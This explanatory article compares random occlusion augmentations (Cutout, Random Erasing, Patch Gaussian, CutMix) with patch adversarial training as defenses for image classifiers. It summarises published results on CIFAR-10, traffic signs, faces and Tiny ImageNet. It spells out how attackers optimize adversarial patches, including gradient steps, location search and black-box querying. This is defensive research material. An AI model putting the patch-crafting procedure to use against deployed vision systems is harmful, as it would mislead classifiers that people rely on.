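# Random occlusion augmentation compared with adversarial patch training

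## What are adversarial patches, and what is random occlusion meant to replace?

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make an image-recognition model err. It can be a garish square in the corner of a photograph or a printed sticker lying in front of a camera, and a person will usually still recognize everything in the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labeled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table and took the picture again, VGG16 labeled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

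Adversarial patches are a type of adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce wrong outputs. Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes that are spread over the whole image but too faint for a person to notice, with a limit on how much any one pixel can change. A patch instead changes only a few of the pixels, but by any amount.

The difference matters for defense because a model trained to withstand faint perturbations can still fail against a conspicuous pattern. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) attacked face-recognition models trained this way with patterned eyeglass frames, simulated on digital images. Under strong attacks, accuracy fell below 40%. Similar training did little to protect a traffic-sign model from stickers on stop signs. When they trained the traffic-sign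 model on images with optimized rectangles instead, it kept more than 90% accuracy on the attacked signs.

Training on patches optimized against the current model at each step is called patch adversarial training. It takes a lot of computation because every attacked training image needs its own attack. Random occlusion training is the candidate replacement that needs far less. It covers a randomly placed region of each training image with a constant, noise or other content chosen without using the model. The augmentation methods Cutout, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian do roughly this, with almost no extra computation.

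### The patched image

Both kinds of training, and the attack itself, use the same description of an image with a patch on it:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * d

Here x is the original image, stored as a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each color channel of each pixel. The mask m is a grid of the same size that holds 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The contents d are the patch's pixel values, the star means entry-by-entry multiplication, and x' is the patched image.

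If a gray image has four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and a patch covers the middle two, then the mask is m = (0, 1, 1, 0). With d = (0.7, 1.0, 0.0, 0.3), the patched image is (0.2, 1.0, 0.0, 0.4). The middle pixels take their values from d and the outer pixels keep their original values, so the outer entries of d have no effect.

Real patches are bigger but still small relative to the image. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used 8×8 patches on the 32×32 color photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten classes. Each patch covers 6.25% of the image and gives the attacker 192 numbers to choose. They kept the patch out of the central 10×10 pixels so that it could not simply hide the object. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, fooled a larger classifier with square patches that covered about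 2% of the image and did not overlap the main object.

### How an attacker optimizes a patch

The model's weights, w, are the numbers it learned in training. The model assigns probabilities f(x; w) to the possible classes, of which y is the correct one. The loss L(f(x; w), y) measures how wrong the output is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Cross-entropy is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1.

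Ordinary training adjusts w to make the loss small. An attacker holds w fixed and adjusts d to make the loss large. The procedure of Rao and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Pick a position for the patch and fill it with random values.
2. Paste the patch onto the image, run the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to d, which gives, for every value in the patch, the direction of change that would raise the loss.
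4. Move every value in the patch by a small fixed step in that direction. With a step of 0.05, a red value of 0.40 becomes 0.45 if its gradient is positive and 0.35 if it is negative.
5. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, so that the patch remains a possible image.
6. Optionally, try shifting the patch by two pixels and keep the shift if the loss rises. This is a simple form of location search.
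7. Go back to step 2, and after a set number of rounds return the patch that produced the highest loss.

Each round is one attack iteration. Because the optimization can stall on a mediocre patch, attackers usually repeat the whole procedure from new random starts, called restarts, and keep the best patch.

Wu and colleagues first slide a plain gray rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, then optimize the pixels inside it at that position.

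### Kinds of patch and kinds of attacker

The procedure above produces an image-specific patch, which is made for one image. Such patches are strong but brittle. Karmon and colleagues found that moving one by a single pixel brought the original class back with high confidence. A universal patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so the attacker optimizes it over many images. Karmon and colleagues did this by drawing a random image from a set of 100, and a random position, at every gradient step. Brown and colleagues also rotated and rescaled the patch during optimization, because an attacker can't control the exact camera angle.

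Universal patches seem to be weaker than image-specific ones. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, Rao and colleagues' universal patches raised the error rate to 74.8%, while their image-specific patches raised it to 100%. The comparison is not quite clean, because the universal patches were also optimized to make the model predict one target class.

That aim separates a targeted attack from an untargeted one. The toaster sticker is targeted because Brown and colleagues maximized the probability of "toaster". An untargeted attack only has to make the model predict any wrong class. Wu and colleagues prefer untargeted attacks for training a defense, since the defender then doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants.

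Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the trained weights and can compute gradients exactly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends this attacker as the standard test, on the security principle that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but not necessarily the reverse.

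A black-box attacker, who has no access to the target model's weights, can still optimize a patch on other models and hope that it works on the target, which is called a transferred patch. Brown and colleagues optimized one on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of ten patches that were optimized on three networks and then pasted onto test images for 127 models. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes patches optimized only on the vision-language model underlying a robot's control model, which it calls the "ancestor", without using the control model's own parameters.

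The other black-box route is to query the target itself. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) attack systems that locate objects in a picture, using only the confidence scores they return. They test many slightly altered copies of a patch and change the patch in the direction that lowers the score, which amounts to estimating the gradient by trial. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), another study of robot control models, covers both attackers who have the gradients and attackers who can only submit images and instructions and observe the robot's predicted actions.

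### Two training objectives

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization nested inside another. The inner problem is the attack, which looks for the change to the input that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the training, which looks for weights that keep even that loss low. They had faint perturbations in mind, but the formulation carries over to patches directly. With E for the average over training images and their labels, the two objectives are:

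Patch adversarial training: minimize over w: E [ maximum over m and d of L(f(x'; w), y) ]

Random occlusion training: minimize over w: E [ average over random m and d of L(f(x'; w), y) ]

The two objectives differ only in the inner operation. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues) and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describe the same two objectives for input perturbations in general, and both equate the averaged one with ordinary data augmentation.

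The maximum takes much more computation to approximate than the average. For the average, the program draws one random m and one random d for each image and makes a normal training update. Over many passes through the data, these draws approximate the average. For the maximum, the program has to run an attack. Rao and colleagues used 25 iterations per attacked image and attacked half of each batch, leaving the other half clean to preserve ordinary accuracy. This takes roughly 13 or 14 times as many passes through the network as normal training. The result is still approximate, because 25 gradient steps find a damaging patch but not necessarily the worst one.

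A model with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss, because an average never exceeds the maximum, but a low average loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. Suppose there were only a thousand possible patches, and a model's loss was 0.1 on 999 of them and 8 on the last. Its average loss would be about 0.11, but an attacker would need only the last patch. Random occlusion may still help, since a model that has learned to classify pictures with any region missing should not depend too heavily on any one region. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks trained this way still have high losses on a few patches.

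### Measuring robustness

Such experiments usually measure robust test error, the share of test images that the model misclassifies either clean or under attack. An image counts as an error if any of the attacker's attempts succeeds on it. Suppose the model classifies ten clean images correctly, but one attempt fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, and a second fools it on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attempt alone gives an error of 30%, but the robust test error is 50% because together they fool the model on five images.

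Random trials are a poor way to estimate robust test error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure. An attack searches for failures instead, but it can miss some. Measured robust test error is therefore a lower bound on the true figure, and it tends to rise as the attacker uses more gradient steps and restarts.

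Rao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models with image-specific patches at random positions, without location search, and varied the number of attack iterations. They had trained the random occlusion model on images with randomly placed patches of random values.

| Attack iterations | Ordinary training | Random occlusion training | Patch adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9% | 54.7% | 16.4% |
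| 100 | 99.8% | 93.8% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 37.9% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 57.2% |

*Robust test error on CIFAR-10, from Rao and colleagues; the patch adversarial training column is for the model trained on patches at random positions.*

Random occlusion removes nearly half of the errors when the attack runs for ten iterations, but almost none when it runs for a thousand. The patch-trained model does much better throughout, but its error also more than triples between the weakest attack and the strongest. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the iterations and seeing whether it succeeds more often. Going from 500 to 1,000 raises the patch-trained model's error by 19 percentage points, so the attack had not converged by 500, and the 57.2% error rate may well be too low.

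## How do Cutout, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian work, and what do they cost?

The random patches of Rao and colleagues are a very simple form of random occlusion. The best-known published versions, Cutout, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian, differ in how they choose the mask m and the contents d of the patched image.

Cutout and Random Erasing were designed to improve accuracy on ordinary and partly hidden objects, and Patch Gaussian was designed for images damaged by noise, blur or bad weather. The first two were published in August 2017, four months before Brown and colleagues published their adversarial toaster sticker, and Patch Gaussian followed in 2019. None of the three was originally meant as a defense against attackers, and none of their papers reports tests against adversarial patches.

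### Cutout

In real scenes, objects often stand partly behind other objects. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, wanted classifiers to use the whole picture instead of a few telltale features that something might hide. They prepared each training image as follows:

1. Normalize the image so that zero stands for the average color of the dataset.
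2. Pick a random pixel as the center of a square.
3. Set every pixel in the square to zero.
4. Train on the result, with the original label.

The square gets a new position each time the image is used in training, and test images are unaltered. The square's side length is the only parameter.

Only the center has to lie inside the image, so the square can hang over the edge. On a 32×32 image, a 16×16 square covers 25% of the pixels if it fits entirely inside, but only 6.25% if its center is in the top left corner. The average over all positions is about 19%. DeVries and Taylor found the overhang critical for good accuracy, probably because the model needs some training images that are mostly visible. Keeping the square inside the image but masking only half of the images worked about as well.

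The best size for the Cutout square depends on the task. Accuracy rose with the side length up to a point, then fell until it was worse than without Cutout. DeVries and Taylor chose a side length of 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 but 8 for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of 10. They attribute this to small details mattering more when the classes look alike.

Added to the usual random flips and crops, Cutout lowered the CIFAR-10 test error of a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, from 3.87% to 3.08%. It lowered the error of the best model at the time from 2.86% to 2.56%. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labeled training images, the error fell from 14.21% to 12.74%. DeVries and Taylor tested only on clean images, although occlusion was their main motivation.

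An early version of Cutout recorded which parts of an image activated the network most strongly and covered those parts the next time the image came up. Random squares performed just as well with less work, so DeVries and Taylor dropped the targeting. That was a sensible choice for clean accuracy, but the result is weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for cases that clean test images rarely contain.

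### Random Erasing

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, were also concerned that training photographs mostly show objects in full view. Their method varies the size and shape of the covered region:

1. With probability 1 − p, leave the image unchanged and stop.
2. Draw the area A of a rectangle, between a minimum and a maximum share of the image.
3. Draw its aspect ratio r. The height is √(A × r) and the width is √(A / r).
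4. Draw a random point for the top left corner. If the rectangle would stick out of the image, go back to step 2.
5. Replace every pixel in the rectangle with random values from 0 to 255.

For classification, "Random Erasing Data Augmentation" sets the erasing probability p to 0.5, the area to between 2% and 40% of the image, and the aspect ratio to between 0.3 and 3.33. If the program draws an area of 10% and an aspect ratio of 0.5 for a 32×32 image, the rectangle is about 7 pixels high and 14 wide. It fits if its left edge is at column 10, but not at column 20.

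Going back to step 2 makes large rectangles rarer than expected from the 2–40% range. A square covering 2% of the image fits at about 74% of the possible corner points, while one covering 40% fits at only about 14%.

Zhong and colleagues compared four ways to fill the erased region on CIFAR-10, using a network whose test error was 5.17% without erasing. Random values lowered the error to 4.31%, the average ImageNet color to 4.35%, black to 4.62% and white to 4.85%. At least for clean accuracy, the choice of fill matters less than erasing a region at all. Keeping the region in one piece matters more than the fill. When they scattered random values over roughly as many separate pixels, the error rose to 6.52%.

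Current software does not necessarily use the fill that worked best. By default, *RandomErasing* in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, fills the rectangle with zeros and covers at most 33% of the image. The rectangle is black if the program erases before normalizing the image, but has the average color if it erases afterwards, which makes the result look much like Cutout. Two experiments described as using "Random Erasing" may therefore have used quite different training images.

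Random Erasing lowered the CIFAR-10 error of the same wide residual network design from 3.80% to 3.08%. Cutout reached the same error, although with a different training schedule. Random Erasing works best when added to other augmentations. On its own, it lowered a smaller network's error from 11.31% to 10.13%, while random cropping alone lowered it to 6.33%.

The gains were larger in person re-identification, which means recognizing the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. On one dataset, the share of searches whose top match was correct rose from 49.9% to 58.1%. In object detection, Random Erasing raised mean average precision, the standard accuracy score, from 69.1% to 71.5%. A method that trained a second network to choose what to hide reached 71.0%. As with Cutout, random occlusion did at least as well as occlusion chosen with a network's help, but the tests again used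 only unattacked images.

Zhong and colleagues tested Random Erasing under occlusion by covering parts of the CIFAR-10 test images with increasingly large rectangles of random values, placed at random. When half of the image was hidden, the model trained with Random Erasing misclassified 56.36% of the images and the ordinary model 75.04%. This is a real benefit, but the test closely resembled the training. The rectangles had the same range of shapes and were filled with the same kind of random values, not values chosen to mislead the model. Only the largest were outside the range of sizes seen in training.

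*IPF-RDA* (2025) reports that both methods are still in common use and that they share a drawback, since a random rectangle can cover the object. The model then trains on, for example, a picture labeled "dog" in which no dog is visible. Rao and colleagues saw a significant drop in accuracy when their own patches could cover the center of the image.

### Patch Gaussian

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, started from a trade-off. In their experiments, Cutout improved accuracy on clean images but not on noisy ones. Adding Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve, to the whole image did the reverse. They combined the two by adding the noise only inside a square:

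1. Scale all pixel values to between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a noise level σ between 0 and a chosen maximum.
3. Make a copy of the image, add noise with standard deviation σ to every value in it, and clip the results to between 0 and 1.
4. Pick a random center and copy the square around it from the noisy image into the original. As in Cutout, the square can hang over the edge.

Patch Gaussian fills the square with a noisy version of the image, so some of the picture may show through. At a noise level of 0.1, a medium pixel value of 0.5 stays between 0.4 and 0.6 about two-thirds of the time. At a level of 1, about 62% of such values leave the permitted range and are clipped to 0 or 1, so little of the picture survives. Patch Gaussian therefore becomes more like Cutout as the noise increases, and more like ordinary whole-image noise as the square grows.

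Lopes and colleagues chose the parameters that made the model most robust to Gaussian noise while keeping a minimum clean accuracy, which was 96.5% for the wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They settled on a 25×25 square with a maximum noise level of 1. Part of the square can fall outside the image, so it covers about 40% of the image on average, compared with 6.25% for the adversarial patches of Rao and colleagues.

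The main test was the Common Corruptions benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to test images at five levels of severity. Mean corruption error compares a model's errors on these images with those of a model trained using only flips and crops. Values below 1 are better than that baseline.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | The same, without noise corruptions |
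|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cutout, 12×12 | 96.8% | 1.265 | 1.185 |
| Cutout, 16×16 | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 |
| Gaussian noise on the whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |

*Wide residual network on CIFAR-10, from Lopes and colleagues.*

Patch Gaussian gave the lowest corruption error and slightly improved clean accuracy. Its advantage remains when the noise corruptions are left out (last column), so training on noise did more than teach the model to handle noise. Cutout gave the best clean accuracy but, at 16×16, almost no overall benefit on corrupted images. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) describes Cutout as a way to improve generalization that was not designed for robustness to corruptions.

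The benefits are smaller on harder datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, Patch Gaussian reduced corruption error for both networks tested, but the smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) similarly reports that Patch Gaussian balanced accuracy and robustness well on the CIFAR datasets, but that its settings seemed less suitable for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

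Lopes and colleagues use "robustness" in this work to mean robustness to non-adversarial corruptions that are likely to occur in practice. They explicitly set aside worst-case perturbations.

### CutMix and other fills

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) argue in *CutMix* that blank or noisy regions waste training pixels. They instead fill the region with the matching part of another training image and mix the two labels by area. If a patch from a cat picture covers a quarter of a dog picture, the new label is 75% dog and 25% cat. On ImageNet, CutMix lowered a standard network's error from 23.68% to 21.40%, while Cutout lowered it to 22.93%. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021) observe in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* that researchers soon moved from erasing regions to mixing images in this way.

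CutMix's different label could affect how a model responds to adversarial patches. Cutout, Random Erasing and Patch Gaussian keep the original label, so the model learns not to change its prediction when a region is covered. CutMix trains the model to recognize what is in the pasted region, and an attacker's patch is also a pasted region.

Yun and colleagues tested CutMix against the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss. This was closer to an adversarial test than anything in the papers that introduced the other three methods. Accuracy on the attacked images was 8.2% for the ordinary model, 11.5% with Cutout and 31.0% with CutMix. But the attack spreads a faint change over the whole image in a single gradient step, so the result is weak evidence about a visible patch optimized over hundreds of steps.

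Some recent defenses fill patches with random contents instead of optimized ones. *ARMOR* (2026), a method for detecting objects in aerial images, puts patches of uniform random noise in the middle of each object during training, on the grounds that optimizing the noise is unstable. More often, defenses use random contents because they require less computation.

### The cost of training

Training a network on an image takes one forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Random occlusion changes the pixels before the image reaches the network, so it adds no further passes.

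Patch adversarial training needs extra passes to compute the attacks. Rao and colleagues attack half of each batch of 100 images for 25 iterations, which takes 50 × 25 = 1,250 forward passes. Training takes another 100, for a total of 1,350 per batch. If the attacker also tries moving the patch in all four directions at every iteration, each iteration takes five forward passes per image instead of one, and the total rises to 6,350. Trying a single random direction is a compromise that takes fewer passes.

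| Training on a batch of 100 images | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 100 |
| Random occlusion training | 100 | 100 |
| Patch adversarial training, random positions | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| The same, trying one move per iteration | 2,600 | 1,350 |
| The same, trying four moves per iteration | 6,350 | 1,350 |

*Calculated from the training settings of Rao and colleagues.*

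Training ran for 200 epochs, or complete passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary training on that schedule takes 10 million forward passes, while patch adversarial training takes 135 million, or 635 million with four trial moves.

Counting only forward passes overstates how much location search slows training, because the trial moves don't need gradients. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, trying four moves makes training take about 30 times as long as ordinary training, rather than 63 times.

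The extra computation did not reduce clean accuracy in Rao and colleagues' experiments. Clean test error was 9.7% with ordinary training and 9.1% with either random occlusion or patch adversarial training at random positions.

Training time can increase by less than the number of passes. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, note that attacking every image for K iterations takes K + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training. They used five iterations, so training should take six times as long. On one graphics processor, ordinary training took about 11 hours and patch adversarial training about two days, a little over four times as long. Data loading and other overheads probably account for the difference, because they don't repeat with every attack iteration.

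Using fewer iterations saves time but can remove the benefit. When Metzen and colleagues started each five-step attack from random values, the model classified only 6% of images correctly under their strongest universal patches, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. Their own method keeps a collection of 1,000 patches and improves them throughout training, so each attack starts from a patch that already works fairly well. That model classified 53% correctly and took about one extra hour to train.

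Searching for the best position can take more computation than optimizing the pixels. A 7×7 rectangle, the size Wu and colleagues used for traffic signs, fits into a 32×32 image in 676 positions. Running a 30-step attack at each of them would take 20,280 steps per image. Wu and colleagues instead test a gray rectangle at each position, which takes 676 forward passes, and then run a single 30-step attack at the position they select. A faster variant uses the gradient to shortlist ten positions and tests only those, but accuracy on attacked stop signs was about 85%, compared with over 90% for the full search.

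The total computation also depends on the number of epochs. Wu and colleagues ran adversarial training on their face-recognition model for only five epochs, so even if each batch takes a lot of computation, the training run need not be very long.

Random occlusion requires none of this attack computation. DeVries and Taylor ran Cutout on the CPU while the GPU was training, and described the improvement as "virtually free." On large datasets it may add training time, because models can need more epochs to benefit. Yun and colleagues found that Cutout and CutMix needed more epochs to converge, and trained all their ImageNet models for 300 epochs. Cutout then improved accuracy by 0.75 percentage points. When Lopes and colleagues trained the same type of network for 90 epochs, Cutout lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points. They also used a smaller square, so the number of epochs may not fully explain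 the difference. Even if random occlusion did require 300 epochs instead of 90, training would take only 3.3 times as long, compared with at least 13.5 times as many passes for the patch adversarial training in the table.

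## How much robustness does random occlusion buy against optimized patches?

Random occlusion training gives very little protection against a white-box attacker who has enough time to optimize a patch. The most direct evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, who trained the same network with and without random occlusion, and with several versions of patch adversarial training, then attacked all the models in the same way.

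### The direct comparison

Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of 43 types of road sign, also at 32×32 pixels. They attacked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,273 traffic-sign test images with image-specific 8×8 patches, again placed away from the center.

The strongest attack used full location search, trying all four moves at every iteration. It made 33 attempts on each image, 30 with 100 iterations each and three with 1,000 each, for a total of 6,000 iterations, or 30,000 forward passes, per image. Attacking one model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images therefore took 30 million forward passes, three times as many as ordinary training on the whole dataset.

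| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random occlusion training | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Patch adversarial training, full location search | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

*Clean test error and robust test error, from Rao and colleagues.*

On CIFAR-10, random occlusion removes about 0.2% as many errors as patch adversarial training does [(100.0 − 99.9) / (100.0 − 45.1)]. On traffic signs, it removes about 21% as many [(98.8 − 79.9) / (98.8 − 10.6)].

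Of the 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary model classified none correctly, the model trained with random occlusion classified one, and the model trained on adversarial patches classified 549. A difference of one image could easily be chance, so random occlusion had no detectable benefit on CIFAR-10.

Random occlusion provides a small benefit on traffic signs. The model trained with it classified about 256 of the 1,273 attacked signs correctly, compared with about 15 for the ordinary model and 1,138 for the patch-trained one. Rao and colleagues also tested a defense that uses a sparse Fourier transform to filter each image before classifying it. Its better version had an error rate of 79.6% on the attacked signs, almost the same as random occlusion, and they concluded that the filter does not improve robustness.

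Traffic signs may be harder to attack under these rules, which kept the patch off the central pixels. A sign's class depends on a small symbol at its center, as Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. Patch adversarial training also worked much better on signs than on CIFAR-10. A version that used less computation, trying only one random move per iteration, did just as well on signs, with an error of 10.4%.

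Clean test error does not reflect these differences. On traffic signs, it was 2.0% with random occlusion and 2.7% with patch training, so a developer who looked only at clean images would have preferred random occlusion.

### How a short attack flatters random occlusion

In the earlier test with randomly placed patches, random occlusion looked far better against a short attack than against a long one. The next table adds more settings from that test and shows the share of patch training's benefit that random occlusion appears to provide in each.

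| Iterations | Restarts | Error with random occlusion | Share of the patch-trained model's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 54.7% | 52% |
| 25 | 3 | 76.1% | 28% |
| 50 | 3 | 86.6% | 16% |
| 100 | 3 | 93.8% | 7% |
| 500 | 3 | 95.1% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 97.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 30 | 99.4% | 1% |

*CIFAR-10, patches at random positions. Errors from Rao and colleagues; shares calculated from their results, using the model trained on optimized patches at random positions.*

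Random occlusion takes almost none of the computation of patch adversarial training, but it provides only about 1% of the benefit against an attack with 30 restarts of 100 iterations each. When the attack stops at ten iterations, random occlusion appears to provide half the benefit.

Doubling the number of iterations, a check that Carlini and colleagues suggest, shows that an attack with too few iterations underestimates the random occlusion model's error. Going from 25 to 50 iterations raised that error by 10.5 percentage points, and going from 50 to 100 raised it by another 7.2. Testing the attack on an undefended model first would not reveal this, because ten iterations were enough to fool the ordinary model on 96.9% of the images.

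The number of restarts matters as well as the number of iterations. Thirty restarts of 100 iterations and three restarts of 1,000 both take 3,000 gradient steps per image. The random occlusion model had higher error against the many short attempts (99.4%, compared with 97.5% for the few long ones), but the patch-trained model had much higher error against the long attempts (57.2%, compared with 33.0%). Each restart draws a new position for the patch, so a plausible explanation is that the random occlusion model has weak spots that are quick to exploit once the patch lands on them, while the patch-trained model takes more iterations to attack.

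Location search doesn't make up for a short attack. When Rao and colleagues combined full location search with only 50 iterations and three restarts, the random occlusion model had an error of 88.9% and seemed to get 14% of the benefit of adversarial patch training. With the full set of 33 attempts, that share fell to 0.2%.

### Does Cutout's constant fill do better?

The comparison by Rao and colleagues is limited because they trained only one small network per method, on tiny images. They also filled the random patches with random values instead of Cutout's constant. Their results don't show whether a constant fill, larger images or a larger network would help.

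*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested Cutout itself on face recognition. The models identified 100 people from 112×112 photographs. The attack optimized the contents of several shapes, including eyeglass frames and stickers, for 100 iterations. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was relatively mild for a patch attack.

| Attacked region | Ordinary training | Cutout | Patch adversarial training |
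|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 89.43% | 92.97% | 80.07% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.15% |
| Sticker | 0.04% | 0.05% | 24.58% |
| Respirator mask | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.20% |
| Random rectangles | 14.12% | 13.85% | 30.77% |
| Irregular shapes | 5.51% | 5.71% | 12.47% |

*Accuracy on face recognition, from Liu and colleagues.*

Cutout improved clean accuracy by 3.5 percentage points but barely changed accuracy under attack. It did slightly worse than ordinary training against random rectangles, the shape closest to its training squares. A constant fill therefore doesn't seem to make random occlusion an effective defense, even on larger images and against an attacker with restricted pixel changes.

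Changing the shape of the occlusion made slightly more difference than Cutout did. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with their own variant, which covers irregular regions of widely varying size instead of squares. Its accuracy was 17.22% against random rectangles and 6.40% against irregular shapes, about 3 and 1 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Against eyeglasses and respirator masks, its accuracy was still 0%.

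Patch adversarial training, using Wu and colleagues' method, also did poorly in this experiment, particularly against eyeglasses, and it reduced clean accuracy by more than nine points. *RADAP* introduces a competing defense and uses the patch-trained model as a baseline, so the results may not show the method at its best.

*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) reports far better results for the same method on another face dataset. After 300 iterations of an eyeglasses attack, accuracy was 0.0% for an ordinary model and 85.9% for the patch-trained one, whose clean accuracy was 99.0%. The two studies used different data and attacks, so they don't contradict each other, but the advantage of patch adversarial training over Cutout on faces could be much larger than the results of Liu and colleagues suggest.

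The same work also reports results on ImageNet, where the images are larger still. Against patches covering 5% of the image, an ordinary model's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while a model trained with the method of Wu and colleagues kept 50.6%. However, that training lowered clean accuracy from 76.6% to 62.0%. Rao and colleagues found no such drop with patch adversarial training, so their finding may not carry over to harder datasets. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* does not test a model trained with random occlusion, so its results show only how much protection random occlusion would have to provide to compete.

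### A mixed result on traffic signs

Saxena and colleagues also used German traffic signs, but with a different form of random occlusion. They placed two square masks filled with zeros on every training image, choosing the positions at random from a fixed grid of 36 and favoring the middle. They designed this training for a defense that masks images at test time, but they also attacked the classifiers without that defense.

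The experiments used a small network trained from scratch on 32×32 images and a much larger one, ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 128×128 images. The patches covered 2.4% of the image, compared with 6.25% in Rao and colleagues' work.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 97.9% | 76.1% |
| Small network, random masks | 97.3% | 70.0% |
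| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, random masks | 97.9% | 80.7% |

*From Saxena and colleagues, without the test-time defense.*

Random masks made the small network less robust and the large one more robust. With 2,000 test images, differences of 6.1 and 4.1 points are probably too large to come from the choice of images. But Saxena and colleagues trained each model only once, and results can vary between training runs of the same method. The two networks differed in size, image resolution and earlier training, so it is hard to say which of these, if any, explains the opposite results.

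One possible explanation for the small network's loss is that hiding the central symbol forces a model to rely more on the rest of the sign. That helps when the symbol is missing, but it could give a patch near the edge more influence. Saxena and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A stronger attack may eliminate the gain for ResNet-50. The attack ran for 100 gradient steps at one random position, without searching for a better location, and the ordinary models still classified more than three-quarters of the images correctly. On CIFAR-10, increasing the restarts from three to 30, with the same number of iterations, removed most of random occlusion's remaining benefit. The ResNet-50 experiment also did not include a patch-trained model, so it cannot show how the four-point gain compares with the gain from patch adversarial training.

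### Universal patches and stronger tests

All these results concern patches made for individual images or individual photographs of a face. Random occlusion might work better against universal patches, which tend to be weaker.

Metzen and colleagues tested random occlusion on the 64×64 images of Tiny ImageNet, using universal patches that covered about 14% of the image. They included CutMix and a method similar to Patch Gaussian that uses uniform instead of Gaussian noise. They trained five models per method and averaged the results.

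Their attacks ran for 2,500 steps and started from random values, pieces of real images, or patches that had worked on the same model earlier in training. Another version removed fine detail from the patch, which sometimes makes it easier to optimize. They tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum, a setting that carries some of each step over into the next, for all attacks except those based on earlier patches. They reported the lowest accuracy any attack produced.

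| Training method | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55% | 2% |
| CutMix | 57% | 2% |
| Uniform noise patches | 57% | 2% |
| Patch adversarial training, five iterations from random values | 57% | 6% |
| Meta adversarial training | 59% | 53% |

*Tiny ImageNet, universal patches, from Metzen and colleagues.*

Both augmentations improved clean accuracy by two points but had no measurable effect on the lowest accuracy under attack. CutMix's mixed labels made no difference here.

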